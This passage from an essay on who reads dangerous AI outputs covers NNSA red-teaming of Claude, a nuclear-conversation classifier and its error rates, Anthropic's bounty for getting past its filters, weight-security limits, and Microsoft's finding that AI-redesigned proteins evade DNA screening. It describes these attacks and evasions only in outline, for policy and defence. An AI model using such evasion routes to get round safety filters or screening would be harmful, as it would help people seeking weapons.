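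### Who reads a model's dangerous answers?

AI developers already have a small version of the Oracle problem. To learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon, they have to ask it, and a person who can tell a useful answer from nonsense often has to read the reply.

For nuclear weapons, the AI company Anthropic gave this job to the National Nuclear Security Administration. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency's experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's model, Claude, a kind of testing called red teaming. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top-secret environment.

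The NNSA's warhead experts are a good choice of reviewer because they already know most of what a model could tell them about building a warhead, so their reading adds few new holders, if any. The declassification conference of 1947 followed a similar principle. But the principle only works for old secrets. If a model worked out something the NNSA didn't know, the experts who reviewed it would become its first holders, as any other reviewers would.

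For biological weapons, Anthropic has relied partly on private organisations. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The company consulted people with biosecurity experience from the consulting firm Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere about how somebody might misuse a model. It also had outside partners test the model, and some of them reported that it behaved differently from anything they had tested before. Anthropic left out the details of the threats it had in mind because publishing them might encourage people to try.

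Outsiders also read dangerous output when they defeat the safeguards. Researchers can apply for an invitation to an Anthropic programme that gives them test questions to try and pays those who find a general method of getting past the company's filters. Anthropic's description of the programme covers how to apply and what it rewards, but not secrecy terms. Anyone who wins the reward has presumably seen some of the answers the filters are meant to block.

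People with far weaker ties to the developers do much of the everyday work of shaping models. Martin and Mercer write that many technology companies employ poorly paid gig workers, whose values are largely unknown, to fine-tune their systems. This doesn't show that these workers read the most dangerous output. If they did, the company would be relying on people it had hardly vetted, who would have little to lose by leaking and might need the money.

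### A nuclear filter that both sides could test

Anthropic and the NNSA later built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into concerning and harmless ones. They faced an awkward problem, since the agency couldn't show the company its secrets and the company didn't want to show the agency its customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they got round it:

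1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year.
2. They then wrote a list of warning signs in conversations, at a level of secrecy that let them share it with Anthropic's staff.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. It generated hundreds of artificial test conversations from examples the agency supplied, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The agency checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the test.

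This resembles clean-room engineering, with the list as the description that passes between the two groups. The officials who had read Claude's most worrying answers didn't need to pass them on, and the engineers could build the filter without reading them. The list isn't completely harmless, because it shows what the agency worries about. Tolman's committee had the same worry about its declassification guide. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers, and each developer that received the list would add to its readers.

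In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were concerning. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 conversations, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent.

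False alarms matter because somebody may have to read them. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about ten harmless conversations for every concerning one. In real use, Anthropic found that it flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless, which presumably spared human readers some work. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

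Anthropic's account leaves out how many NNSA staff read Claude's answers, what terms they agreed to, and what the agency did with the answers afterwards. The ordinary rules for nuclear secrets may have covered all of this, but a developer who wanted to copy the arrangement for another subject would have to work out those parts alone.

A classifier that reads everything is itself a trusted insider, and Martin and Mercer suggest vetting AI systems somewhat as employers vet people. The document a developer publishes about a model's purpose and test results could serve as its CV. If a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute kept records of AI systems that had misbehaved, these would work like a criminal record. Martin and Mercer also suggest having models from different companies check one another. This might catch errors that copies of one model would share, though models trained on much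 the same text could still have many errors in common.

### Guarding the model more closely than the reader

Anthropic's strictest controls in 2025 protected the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. An employee who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval under a two-person rule. Access expired after a limited time.

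An organisation could apply the same steps to opening an Oracle's answer, and the second person could approve the request without seeing the answer. This would stop idle reading, such as when the administrator checked the restored file in the lock example. But an expiry time achieves much less for an answer than for weights, because the reader still knows the answer after access ends.

Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. A large model's weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them over a slow connection, which gives the company time to notice. The limit would not slow the leak of an idea that fits in one sentence.

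Anthropic's standard was also designed to counter different threats from those a review panel faces. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to the systems that handle the weights. It left out insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. That was a reasonable starting point for protecting weights, but for a panel it would leave out almost everyone who matters, because reviewers need access to the dangerous material to do their job.

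Anthropic thinks a model could contribute most to a biological or chemical weapon by helping somebody through a long process over many conversations, so its new safeguards weren't aimed at single, commonly available facts. If that is right, a reviewer who reads one flagged exchange learns little that would let them do harm. This may change as models become capable of discoveries, since one short answer could then contain the important step.

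Anthropic may exempt an organisation from some of its filters if it already has a relationship with that customer, has checked that the customer is legitimate and reasonably secure, and knows that the customer has followed the rules before. The company keeps monitoring these customers and can turn the filters back on. But the checks it describes apply to organisations rather than to the individuals who read and remember the answers.

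### What developers tell each other

Test results need their own reviewers, because a published test of a model's biological knowledge can show an attacker which models are helpful and which subjects worry the testers. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidelines from an industry body for leading AI developers, a developer would publish the research question behind a biological safety test but share the model's specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets only in private. Fully specified threat models and detailed methods fall in between.

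The right tier of access can depend on the result. A developer should normally publish its general findings, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that even a general finding may be too sensitive if it confirms a specific new biological threat. So somebody has to read the result to decide who else may read it. The forum likewise publishes its own work on biology only after experts in the field have reviewed it. Arrow described a similar problem for buyers, who can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it.

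Keeping test questions private also keeps them out of models' training data, where they would inflate the scores. Artificial questions like those Anthropic generated are easier to protect because a developer can replace a leaked set, but writing new ones still takes someone who can recognize a dangerous question.

### Lending dangerous data to strangers

The most complete public scheme for controlling readers covers data from a study of AI-designed proteins. In tests run entirely on computers, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA-order screening software missed them. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the research, they then worked with four DNA companies to test and repair the software. Wittmann and eleven co-authors published the paper in *Science* in October 2025.

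Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, describes the project as confidential for about two years. The team followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it quiet until a fix is ready. For ten months it worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others, and published only after the improved software was in wide use. Some of the officials and biosecurity experts it consulted wanted everything published so that the work could be repeated, while others wanted restraint.

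The team's solution was to publish the paper and withhold some of the data and software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, now decides who may have them. It works like this:

- A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
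- IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so that a researcher need not receive all of it.
- Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

The scheme also includes long-term provisions, which secrecy agreements often lack. IBBIS can declassify the material when it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the programme running permanently.

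In Bostrom's terms, the team released an idea hazard and kept back a data hazard. Readers learned that AI could disguise a harmful protein from the screening software, but not the details of how to do it. Publishing was defensible only because the repair came first, and the repaired software still isn't perfect. A panel could treat the lock trick the same way, telling the public that the old design was weak only once the manufacturer had a new one, though replacing locks takes much longer than updating software. The panel would have nothing safe to publish about an answer that nobody knows how to defend against.

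Each approval also creates at least one more holder. If each approved researcher had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the material, a leak would become more likely than not at the 69th approval. The committee can keep each person's chance low by checking requests carefully, and the tiers limit what any one of them could give away. But the committee has no natural stopping point, because each new applicant may be as deserving as the last. A sensible committee might therefore consider how many people already have access to the most sensitive tier when it decides on the next request.

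Microsoft describes the scheme as a durable alternative to secrecy and hopes that other fields will copy it. *Science* accepted it, and as far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. In its account, Microsoft doesn't report how many people have asked for the data or how many IBBIS has approved, so readers can't yet tell how strict the committee is.
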